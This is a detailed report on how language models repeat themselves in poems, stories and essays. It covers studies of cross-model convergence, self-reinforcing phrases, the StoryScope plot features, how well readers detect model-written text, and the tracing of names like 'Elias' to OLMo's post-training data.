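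Smaller models usually gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is now of historical interest. The human comparison is limited because the eight people were the researchers themselves, who all worked or studied at one institution. The general public would probably have varied more. Even so, the researchers' answers varied more than those of the three leading models they were compared with, when those models were given a plain request.

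It is less clear whether GPT-4o should vary its car recommendation. Zhang and colleagues point out that any one person would keep naming the same car, and only a group of people would name many. An assistant acts as a single adviser to each user, but across all users it takes the place of many advisers.

Stories have the same problem as the car advice. Dhingra cites work by Xu and colleagues in which models' stories differed in wording but reused the same plot elements.

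### A million poems

A few dozen answers can show that a model repeats itself, but not what else it can write. Matthews and Hamilton therefore collected about 1.1 million English poems. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a request for every combination, so that no single wording could bias the results. Sixteen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered all 70,680 requests.

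For each model, form and topic, Matthews and Hamilton averaged the Jaccard similarity of all pairs of poems. Haiku scored highest, at 0.159, and couplets lowest, at 0.082. The two prison haiku, by models from different organisations, are about as similar as two haiku on one topic by the same model, although Matthews and Hamilton presumably picked that pair because it was striking. Poems by the same model were generally more alike than poems by randomly chosen models on the same topic and in the same form.

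Some words and openings turned up constantly:

| Habit | Models | Share of poems |
|---|---|---|
| "light" | All 16 | More than 40%, up to 65% |
| "quiet" | GPT-OSS 20B | 66% |
| "world" | Qwen3 family | Up to 63% |
| "plea" | Gemma 3 family | 26–53% (at most 2% in any other model) |
| Opening "in twilight's hush" | Ministral 3 family | 16.8% |
| Opening "in the hush" | GPT-OSS 20B | 7.9% |

Six of the most frequent openings started with "beneath the", followed by "weight", "boughs", "moon's", "sky", "hush" or "oak". The models also gave unrequested titles to more than a quarter of the poems, and most of these titles appeared more than once. For example, 1,219 poems by 11 models were called "The Weight of Light".

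The figure for "light" doesn't show overuse, because there is no matching rate for human poets, who also like the word. The openings are harder to explain as ordinary taste, because a poet who began 16.8% of their poems with the same three words would stand out.

The poems also contained many rare words and rhymes. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, counting only rhymes no more than two lines apart, and OLMo 3.1 32B rhymed the most, at 6,929. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the figure was 12%. The real gap is probably smaller, because a larger collection accumulates more pairs that occur only once or twice, which raises the share of the top 1%.

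Matthews and Hamilton call the models "lazy" because they have large vocabularies but seldom use them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants more variety, since a word that a model produces once in 10,000 poems is easier to elicit than one it never produces. However, some of the rare words are errors, such as "unrelentless", which Qwen models wrote in 20 poems, or fragments, such as "eting" from a hyphenated "fleeting". The study didn't assess whether the unusual poems were any good. Matthews and Hamilton released the requests but withheld the poems to avoid helping anyone train models to write poetry, so a full recount would require generating new poems.

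### How strong is the "Artificial Hivemind" evidence?

The "time is a river" experiment was part of a larger study. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations, chose 100 of them and drew 50 answers to each from every model. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the answers were. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

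Much of the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 comes from the choice of comparison. Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a better baseline by comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, since both texts are short English metaphors about time.

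| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs by the same model (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, as labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Pairs with different ideas, as grouped by their embeddings | 61% | 32% |

The first row comes from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore two to three times as common among all pairs as among pairs with different ideas. The models repeat themselves, but a score of 0.8 for a single pair is weak evidence of whether its ideas match.

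Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to record what each metaphor compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used a weaver, although the weaver had appeared as a second cluster on the original plot. The answers were therefore even more concentrated on a single metaphor than the two clusters suggested. But "time" was an unusually favourable example for showing repetition, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which also included love, silence and the Internet.

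Neither study has a human baseline, and people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to collect human metaphors, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left them out.

A tester can avoid the threshold problem by first grouping the answers by idea, either by hand or with a model whose labels a person has checked, and then computing the collision probability. If an embedding score is the only practical option, the tester should also report the score for answers known to contain different ideas.

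### Do models converge on one another?

Parikh avoided embeddings by asking for single-word answers and counting exact matches. The census put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. "Oak" was equally dominant when Parikh left out the one-word instruction, so that limit did not cause the agreement.

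For 20 of the categories, psychologists had already recorded which answer people gave first. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. For trees, only 31% of people said "oak" first. At the average rates, three assistants would all give the top answer about a third of the time, and three people about 5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. They agreed far more than the models did when naming a country, with 66% of them giving the United States first, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

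Stories show a similar gap. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with short stories people had posted in reply, and gave the prompts to ten models. A judge then compared a reference story with two others and chose the one whose narrative was closer. If the source made no difference, each candidate would be chosen half the time. For most models, a story was closer to another story by the same model in 80% to 90% of comparisons. A human story was closer to another human story in only 30.8% of comparisons, and was usually closer to a model's story.

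The first of those two figures compares stories by the same model, while the second compares stories by different people. One person given the same prompt twice might repeat a plot too. Comparing different models is fairer, and the gap remains. When human judges saw a story by one model, they found a story by another model more similar to it than a human-written story was in 91% of cases. The human stories all had at least 100 upvotes, and forum readers may favour unusual plots, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

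A much bigger study of stories is harder to interpret because it includes no human writers for comparison. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, analysed 51,240 stories by five models, using 213 features such as how the conflict ends and whose viewpoint the narrator takes. Stories by two models were 41% closer when the models had the same prompt than when they had different prompts on similar subjects. People would also write more similar stories from the same prompt, so the 41% figure doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from the models' habits rather than the prompt. Sedaghat Payam tried to remove the prompt's influence by excluding the features most closely related to each prompt, and the result changed by less than one percentage point. But this excluded only about two of the 213 features, so it was a weak test.

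All this seems to conflict with Matthews and Hamilton's conclusion that "all models collapse, but in different ways". They found "plea" in up to half of the poems by one model family and almost nowhere else. Graphite likewise found that about 65% of tells belong to a single model family. Character names also vary by family. Gemma favours Elara, while several others favour Elias, the name of the lighthouse keeper in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026).

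The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different levels of the text. Models give the same most obvious answer, such as the oak, the river or the word "light", but differ in their secondary habits. The census contains evidence of both. When models didn't give the top answer, they usually gave the same second one. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. But models from the same family also shared rare answers more often than chance would predict. Jiang and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. In a pool of answers from 25 models, the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if all the models wrote alike, and one if each had a style entirely its own.

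For a user, switching to another company's assistant will therefore change the phrasing more reliably than the idea.

It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 requests from the Hivemind study and a psychological test in which the models list unusual uses for everyday objects. The average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the test, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the Hivemind requests. The direction of change was the same in all 1,000 resampled analyses.

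The larger drop may partly reflect format, because Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, and newer models might lay out their lists in the same way. The census does not have this problem, and its results are mixed. Across six major model families, newer models gave more conventional answers, but the trend was no longer significant once Parikh compared only models of similar size. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional from release to release. Claude did too until Opus 4.5, the most conventional model in the census, but several of its later releases, including Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, moved back towards rarer answers. These results do not establish that the whole field is steadily converging, and the reversal in Claude suggests that developers can influence this trend.

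### What happens to a group of writers

Similar answers matter most when many people use them. The best-known experiment on this comes from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, a 2024 paper by Doshi and Hauser. They asked people to write short stories online and gave some access to story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories by writers with access as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the benefit was greatest for the less creative writers. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the model while the group produces a narrower range of stories.

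Other experiments support the group effect. Sedaghat Payam describes one by Anderson and colleagues, in which people who used a language model for ideas came up with more similar ones than people who used a non-AI aid such as "Oblique Strategies", a deck of cards with creative prompts. Both groups had help, so outside help in general can't explain the effect. According to Dhingra, Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with a post-trained model were less varied than essays written with a base model. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) adds that Padmakumar and He attributed this to the less varied text that the post-trained model contributed.

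These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect with current models is uncertain. According to the review *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, the effect also depends on the writer's expertise, the task, how they prompt the model and how much they rely on its output.

The share of writers who use a model's ideas affects how alike their stories are more than one might expect, because two stories share a model's idea only if both writers took one. Suppose the ideas an assistant gives to two users match 30% of the time, and ideas people think of themselves never match. If every writer uses the assistant's idea, 30% of pairs of stories will match. If half of them do, both writers in a pair will have used it only a quarter of the time, so 7.5% of pairs will match.

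## Recognising the habits in stories and other long texts

A reader can find a model's habits by comparing many short answers or by reading one long text, where anything the model does often will appear many times in several thousand words.

### What length adds

Suppose a model ends one paragraph in four with a sentence that states a lesson. A three-paragraph answer will usually contain at most one such ending, and few readers will mind. At the same rate, an 80-paragraph story will contain about 20, and readers will start to predict them.

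In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) counted phrases in *The Inner Life of an AI*, a 2022 memoir of about 31,000 words that one person compiled from ChatGPT's output. The memoir contains "as an AI" 110 times, or once every 280 words, "I began to" more than 50 times and "despite these challenges" 16 times. In an equally long excerpt from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American historian's memoir, the most common three-word phrase, "he could not", occurs 22 times. Massaro also divided the number of different four-word sequences in each text by the total number, and got 0.99 for Adams and 0.76 for ChatGPT.

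This comparison is between an old model and an admired stylist, and some of the repetition may come from joining separate answers into one book. But Massaro found a gap in the same direction between much larger collections of 8 million words each. The ratio was 0.89 for human texts and 0.69 for texts by a range of models.

### How a text strengthens its own patterns

A fixed habit could explain these counts on its own, but a long text can also strengthen a habit, because the network computes the probabilities for each new token from the text so far. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that repeating a phrase makes it more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) later measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop* and named it the self-reinforcement effect.

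In one experiment, researchers gave a model about the size of GPT-2 Large the same sentence several times in a row and recorded the probability of each word. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy made more than 90% of tokens more likely. Further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off. The probabilities rose fastest for sentences that were already likely, so a model's stock phrases are probably the most prone to repetition.

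Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the effect in larger models too. When they repeated "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then kept only two tokens the same in each copy and randomised the rest. If the two tokens were next to each other, the first soon raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4. If other tokens separated them, the probability rose to about 0.2, however far apart they were. The effect was stronger in larger models.

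The result for separated tokens matters most for style, because readers often complain about a sentence pattern that recurs with different words each time. "It wasn't the cold that" could make a matching second half more likely later in the story, even with different nouns. Yan and colleagues didn't test this on fiction or on current assistants, but it would follow naturally from their findings.

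They also suggest that models learn the effect partly from human writing. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. An article about a crater, for example, keeps using the word "crater". *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes another explanation for repetition loops, which is that circuits in the trained network copy earlier text. The two explanations may describe the same process, since repeated training data affects how those circuits develop.

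Feeding a model copies of a sentence is artificial, but *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found the same effect in text that a model generated itself. The effect was strong with greedy decoding and much weaker when the software drew tokens at random.

### Word-for-word repetition in long outputs

Some models still repeat themselves word for word when they write at length. *POLARIS* (2026) reports that in a typical long story by LongWriter-Zero-32B, 58% of non-empty lines were exact copies of earlier lines. Those stories averaged 11,500 words. On two other sets of prompts, where the model's outputs averaged 2,500 to 3,400 words, its repetition score was less than a fifth as high. The prompts also differed, so length may not explain the whole gap.

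The failure can also come late, so someone who checks only the opening can miss it. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) gives an example of a story that runs normally for 18 chapters before chapter 19 turns into a string of loosely connected words, including "inspiring hope restoration progress evident visibly transformed landscapes".

Stronger models have largely stopped repeating long passages. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compared 100 texts from each of four GPT models with Project Gutenberg books of matching length. The method counts repeated strings of characters. In "banana", the two-letter strings are "ba", "an", "na", "an" and "na", so two of the five are repeats. The earlier GPT models produced unusually long repeated passages that added little information. GPT-5's longest repeats were about as long as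 those in human books, although its texts averaged 600,000 characters, the length of a novel.

GPT-5's texts still varied less from one to the next than human books did. They also reused their own earlier wording less, which Tanaka-Ishii interprets as a weaker tendency to refer back to what the text has already established. This is compatible with the complaint that model fiction is repetitive, because counting identical strings doesn't detect the repetition in a story that ends every scene with a new lesson in new words.

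The blogger recordcrash, in *How to Identify AI-Written Web Fiction*, considers this kind of repetition the main sign of model-written fiction. Recordcrash writes that once a model's story has settled into a set of clichés, it keeps returning to them, whereas even a bad human writer will notice and stop using them for a while. This is one reader's impression, and a fixed habit could produce the same repetition without any self-reinforcement.

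A tester can try to separate the two explanations by counting a pattern in each third of the text. Counts of 7, 6 and 7 suggest a fixed habit, while counts of 2, 6 and 12 suggest a growing one, since a fixed rate would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The increase could also come from the story itself, because endings tend to be more reflective. To check this, the tester can have the model write the last third again in a fresh conversation, from a plot summary. If the pattern becomes much rarer, the earlier text was probably making it more common.

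### Six levels to check

The following invented passage contains common habits at six levels, from the sentence to the theme.

> The kitchen smelled of rain, old coffee and regret. Nora's chest tightened as she lifted her father's watch from the drawer. It had stopped. Outside, the sky was as grey as her thoughts.
>
> "You knew," she said.
>
> Her brother looked at the floor. "There's something else."
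>
> She closed her hand around the watch, and her breathing slowed. Some things, she understood now, did not need to be repaired. They only needed to be held.

| Level | What to mark | In the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence rhythm | Lists of three, and very short sentences after longer ones | "rain, old coffee and regret", "It had stopped." |
| Paragraph endings | A last sentence that states a lesson | "They only needed to be held." |
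| Body and senses | Feelings shown through the chest, breath or hands, smells, and weather that matches the mood | The tight chest, the slow breathing, the smell of the kitchen and the grey sky |
| Scene shape | The order of description, dialogue and reflection | A room, an object, clipped dialogue, a hint and a reflection |
| Plot | How the trouble ends | Nora accepts her loss, and nobody asks what the "something else" is |
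| Theme | Whether the story states its own meaning | The last two sentences explain it |

Each of these choices is fine on its own, and a reader who saw only this passage might like it. The choices become a problem when the next scene also opens with a smell and ends with Nora understanding something.

The easiest method is to go through the text once for each level. A reader can count sentence patterns per 1,000 words, but for scenes a share is more useful, such as nine of twelve scenes ending in reflection. Plot and theme can't be judged from a single page, and it takes several stories to show that a model favours a plot. Results at every level should be compared with human stories of the same genre and length.

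### StoryScope

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on plot and theme in *StoryScope*. They built it in six steps:

1. They took 10,272 human short stories from anthologies in Books3, a collection of pirated e-books.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each story into a writing prompt that kept its main characters, setting and thematic direction.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote a story from every prompt. With the originals and after 24 refusals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.
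4. GPT-5.1 compared structured summaries of 600 stories and proposed questions on which the writers differed, such as how often a story jumps in time. After merging near-duplicates, 304 questions remained. The researchers call them features.
5. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every story.
6. The researchers trained classifiers on the answers and tested them on stories from prompts that the classifiers had not seen.

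The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each kind of writer. F1 combines the share of that kind of writer's stories that the classifier identifies correctly with the share of its guesses for that kind that are right. A perfect score is 100.

| What the classifier used | Human or model? | Which of the six writers? |
|---|---|---|
| All 304 features | 96.0 | 77.3 |
| 257 features without style | 93.2 | 68.4 |
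| 39 style features | 85.8 | 60.4 |
| 30 core features | 84.8 | 46.5 |
| The raw text (ModernBERT) | 99.9 | 99.8 |

A program that reads the raw text can detect model fiction almost perfectly without any of these questions, so the features are more useful for showing what differs apart from the wording. Russell and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and other surface faults. The score without style features fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. Editing a model's sentences can therefore leave its storytelling habits almost untouched.

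The next table shows some of the largest differences, with the five models averaged.

| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments explicitly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion appears mainly through explicit labels | 29% | 8% |
| Smell is among the main senses | 57% | 82% |
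| The story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choice settles the ending | 46% | 69% |
| The ending comes through inner understanding | 27% | 47% |
| The story takes a mixed view of the protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| The story names other works | 47% | 24% |

Human stories also had more flashbacks and jumps in time. According to the paper's text, 67% of human stories break the fourth wall, compared with 39% of model stories. These percentages seem to be a mistake, because the paper's full table lists 0.67 and 0.39 as average scores on a scale.

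The figures on theme and emotion support checking for stated morals and bodily clichés, but these signs are weak evidence that a model wrote any particular story. More than half of the human narrators also explained their theme. If half the stories in a pile came from models, a story whose narrator explained the theme would have about a 60% chance of having come from a model.

The comparison probably overstates the difference between models and ordinary human writers. The human stories had already passed an editor, and 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports that they include work by Joyce Carol Oates, Stephen King and Harlan Ellison. The models wrote from a short prompt that preserved the original story's thematic direction, which may have encouraged them to state the theme. Stories by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi had median lengths of about 3,000 words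 or fewer, compared with 5,000 for people, which left less room for subplots. But length can't explain the overall result, because the classifier without style features again scored 93.2 on a sample with matching lengths.

The models were also more like one another than like people. When Russell and colleagues averaged the story features for each model and for the human writers, the two most different models were slightly closer to each other than any model was to the human average. Human stories also tended to be more unusual. Of the six stories written for each prompt, the human one was the rarest 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. But models did write some unusual stories. The rarest 1% of the test stories consisted of 42 by people and 41 by models, although the models had written five times as many overall.

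Each model also had habits of its own:

| Model | Habits compared with the other writers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Events escalate little, the narrative voice stays even, epilogues are common and dreams rare |
| GPT-5.4 | Gossip drives the plot in 64% of stories (44–55% elsewhere), and narrators look back over years or decades |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Endings are tidy and long, 88% of settings are bleak, and characters enter through external description |
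| DeepSeek V3.2 | Important context comes early |
| Kimi K2.5 | Few distinctive habits |

The habits of individual models are less certain than the differences between people and models as a whole. The abstract that 404 Media quotes lists dream sequences as GPT's habit, while another version of the paper lists gossip. The classifier often confused DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi with one another when it didn't use style features. Newer releases may also have different habits, as they do with individual phrases.

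### Plots that come back

StoryScope compares general features of stories, while *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) looks for specific events that recur across them. One of its examples starts from Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 continued the story 100 times and never wrote anything similar. In 50 versions the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 he told him to take the second right, and 16 versions mentioned a bakery.

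To measure this more generally, they used 50 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with versions by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. They cut each story into short segments. At each cut, they had a model continue the story 20 times, and GPT-4 judged whether the events of each later segment also appeared in those continuations. They call a match an echo. The score for segment *i* is

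$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} 0.9^{\,j} \ln p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} 0.9^{\,j}}$$

where *p* is the share of continuations from cut *j* that contain the event. Earlier cuts get more weight, because an event that a model predicts from the opening is more of a stock event than one it predicts from the sentence before. If every continuation contains the event, the score is 0. If half do from every cut, it is 0.69, and if one in 20 does, it is 3.00.

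Human stories scored far higher than the models' stories. Models seldom reproduced the events in human stories but often reproduced those in their own. Each model's ability to predict its own writing explains only part of this gap. When GPT-4 supplied the continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points on the television plots and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, while the gap between LLaMA-3's stories and human ones was more than 6 points.

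The scores show that models rarely predict human plots, but the size of that gap should be treated with caution. An event with no echoes has an estimated probability of zero, which would make its logarithmic score infinite, so it needs an arbitrary maximum score. In a printed example the highest score is 13.82, which corresponds to a probability of one in a million. Twenty continuations are too few to establish a probability that low, since an event with a true probability of 5% would be absent from all 20 about 36% of the time.

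Xu, Jojic and colleagues ran into this limit with a story they built by generating 100 candidates for each segment and keeping the most unusual. The story matched the human level when they scored it with 20 continuations, but fell 6.4 points short of the human story when they used 100 continuations.

They also found that the pace differed, with the score dropping right after a surprising event more often in model stories. The researchers connect this with hasty endings that leave the suspense unresolved, like the "something else" in the invented passage. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 are old models, but the newer models in StoryScope also wrote stories that resembled one another.

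### How much does the shared prompt explain?

Sedaghat Payam's finding that stories by two models were 41% closer when they shared a prompt comes from a November 2026 audit of the StoryScope data. The audit used this index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{D_{\text{similar}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{similar}}}$$

Here *D* is the average distance between two models' stories from the same or similar prompts. The index depended heavily on how similar the other prompts were and on who answered the questions about the stories.

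| Comparison | Index |
|---|---|
| Three most similar prompts, all 10,248 prompts | 0.41 |
| Closest prompt only, similarity of at least 0.75 (690 prompts) | 0.25 |
| Closest prompt only, similarity of at least 0.80 (383 prompts) | 0.17 |
| 40 prompts and 14 features, StoryScope's answers | 0.38 |
| The same 40 prompts and 14 features, Sedaghat Payam's answers | 0.19 |

The decline in the first three rows is partly built into the method. As the other prompt gets closer to the original, its stories should also become more like the original's. If the two prompts were identical, the index would be about zero, even if all the models told the same story every time. The index therefore measures how much sharing an exact prompt matters. It can't measure how much similarity would remain without the prompt's influence, and Sedaghat Payam warns against reading it that way.

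Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison, which included human stories, is better evidence of a shared habit than the index is.

The last two rows raise a different problem, because the index fell by half when Sedaghat Payam answered 14 of StoryScope's questions again for 400 stories, with the help of preliminary AI labels. For the 200 stories with a detailed comparison, the new answers matched StoryScope's 85.5% of the time on whether the narrator says "I" or "she", but only 29% of the time on how explicit the causes of events are. These percentages count only exact matches, which is a strict test because neighbouring points on a scale count as disagreement. In Russell and colleagues' own check, two people agreed with Gemini on 86% of 240 answers.

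None of the audit's 14 questions covered whether the narrator explains the theme, so the audit is not evidence for or against the 77% and 52% figures. One question covered how a story mainly shows its characters' inner lives, and the answers matched in only 35% of stories, which is a reason to treat the 81% figure for bodily emotion as approximate.

### Essays, articles and reports

Models show similar habits in non-fiction. *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2025) compared parallel texts written by people and models. Russell and colleagues summarise the result as a narrow grammatical and rhetorical style that differs from the range of human writing. One mark of this style is the present participial clause, as in the invented sentence "The council approved the plan, highlighting its commitment to growth." Post-trained models used such clauses at two to five times the human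 rate.

"Signs of AI writing", a guide by Wikipedia's volunteer editors, warns about the same construction. The editors object to it because it often adds an empty comment on why a fact matters. They also flag inflated claims of importance, lists of three and vague references to what experts think. The guide grew out of cleaning up encyclopedia articles, where saying that a village railway station "stands as a testament" to something is plainly out of place, though the phrase might be acceptable in a speech.

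The levels for fiction need only small changes to work for other long texts. At the end of a paragraph, a tester can look for a sentence about significance instead of a moral. Instead of comparing the shapes of scenes, they can check whether every section has the same shape, such as a claim, three supporting points and a balanced conclusion. For the text as a whole, they can count how many times it states its main point. As a quick test, they can also delete the last sentence of each paragraph, and if most of the cuts lose nothing, the endings are a habit.

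Models write in this style by default, but they can often write in others. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that models can imitate a target style convincingly with the right model, prompt and settings. Some dimensions of style were easy to reproduce, but at least one was particularly hard.

### How well do readers recognise model text?

People who use language models a lot can be very good at recognising text written by one. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell and two colleagues asked five such people to judge whether a model had written each of 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article.

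A lone reader should expect to do worse than a group. If five readers each made independent mistakes on 7% of articles, their majority vote would be wrong only about once in 325 articles. The study also used complete articles written either by people or by models, whereas much real text is a mixture. Russell and colleagues say that human text partly edited by a model is harder to detect.

Experience with one kind of text may not carry over to another. The blogger recordcrash, who reads a lot of web fiction, was fooled by a piece of model-written fan fiction and became suspicious only after starting a second story by the same writer. The blogger used to judge a story by its first three chapters, but models now pass that test.

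Readers can also be wrong about human writing. The same blogger quotes a story with two consecutive fragments that begin with "Not", but believes that a person wrote it. The blogger also suspects that people are starting to imitate the style. Neither guess can be confirmed from the text, and readers who never learn who wrote a text can't tell how often they are wrong.

Mistakes can harm authors. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated. The detection company Pangram, where Russell is an intern, flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. If that share is right, a reader who misjudges 7% of both human and model novels would, in every 100 novels, identify about 19 of the 20 written by models and wrongly accuse five or six human authors.

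## Tracing one habit back to the training data or reward

Counting can show that a model overuses a word or a plot, but to remove the habit, a developer also has to know which training data or reward produced it. Two investigations from the spring of 2026 looked for the causes of such habits. One was about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, who appears in stories by models from several companies, and the other was about the goblins that began to appear in ChatGPT's metaphors.

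### The procedure

1. Measure how often the habit occurs, with fixed requests and independent calls, so that later counts are comparable.
2. Find out where it clusters by comparing models, versions, system prompts and kinds of request.
3. Count it separately in each body of training data: the base model's texts, the fine-tuning examples, and the preferred and rejected answers used in preference training.
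4. Check which rewards favour it. A reward is the score that an answer receives during reinforcement learning. Compare the scores of answers with and without the habit.
5. Remove the suspected data or reward, retrain the model and measure again. If the suspect is a set of examples, train a second copy without an equal number of randomly chosen examples, as a control.

In step 4, both answers have to respond to the same request. Otherwise a reward that gives high scores to fantasy stories in general would look like a reward for goblins.

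Only the fifth step, retraining, can establish a cause. A word may be common in a dataset because an older model wrote the dataset, while the new model learned the word somewhere else. Retraining is expensive, and neither of the two investigations published a clean version of this step.

### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent each of five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times to each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They then had another model pick out the names, places and professions in the 20,000 stories, and looked for a small set of words that covered most of them.

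At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words are the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the professions keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor; and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. Claude called 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". "Lighthouse" appeared in only 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people posted on a Reddit writing forum. Those writers were answering more specific prompts, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

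The names differ by model. Gemini used "Elias" about 10,800 times per million words, while Claude used it only nine times. The most common name was "Mara" for GPT and "Elara" for OLMo. All four models used "lighthouse" more than 1,300 times per million words, so they overlapped more in setting than in character names.

OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the only one of the four models with public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched that data for the words. The table gives rates per million words.

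| Body of text | "Elias" | "Elara" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Web fiction in OLMo's pre-training data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Stories in OLMo's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
| Stories written by OLMo | 893 | 6,626 | 1,959 |
| Stories written by all four models | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |

"Elias" is about 20 times as common in the post-training stories as in published novels, and OLMo uses it 17 times as often as those stories do. The average for all four models is 46 times the post-training rate, but most of that comes from Gemini, whose training data are not public. This is fairly clear evidence that the names come from post-training. The evidence is not as clear for the lighthouse, which is less than twice as common in the post-training stories as in novels, although OLMo uses it almost 200 times as often as those stories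 do.

The post-training rates may be too low because Hamilton and Mimno used an automatic classifier to find the stories. Its published accuracy implies that it mistook about a third of the non-fiction in a test set for fiction. If half of the supposed stories were not fiction, the rate of "Elias" in the real ones would be about 105 per million, and OLMo would still use the name more than eight times as often.

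### Which stage did the words come from?

Hamilton and Mimno also counted the stories that contained at least one of the 11 words in each stage of OLMo's post-training.

| Stage | Stories | With at least one of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

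The third column adds up to 3,010, but the paper's text gives 3,053. The difference is too small to affect the argument, and the 3.8% share the paper reports fits 3,010.

The stages contain different requests, so the rising share doesn't necessarily show that each stage favoured lighthouse stories more than the one before. About three quarters of all the stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The main topics in the post-training stories include fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Someone who asks for a story about a cartoon character has already chosen the hero, so Elias is unlikely to appear. Only 2.6% of the WildChat stories contain one of the 11 words, compared with 20.4% in a set of exercises on following several instructions at once.

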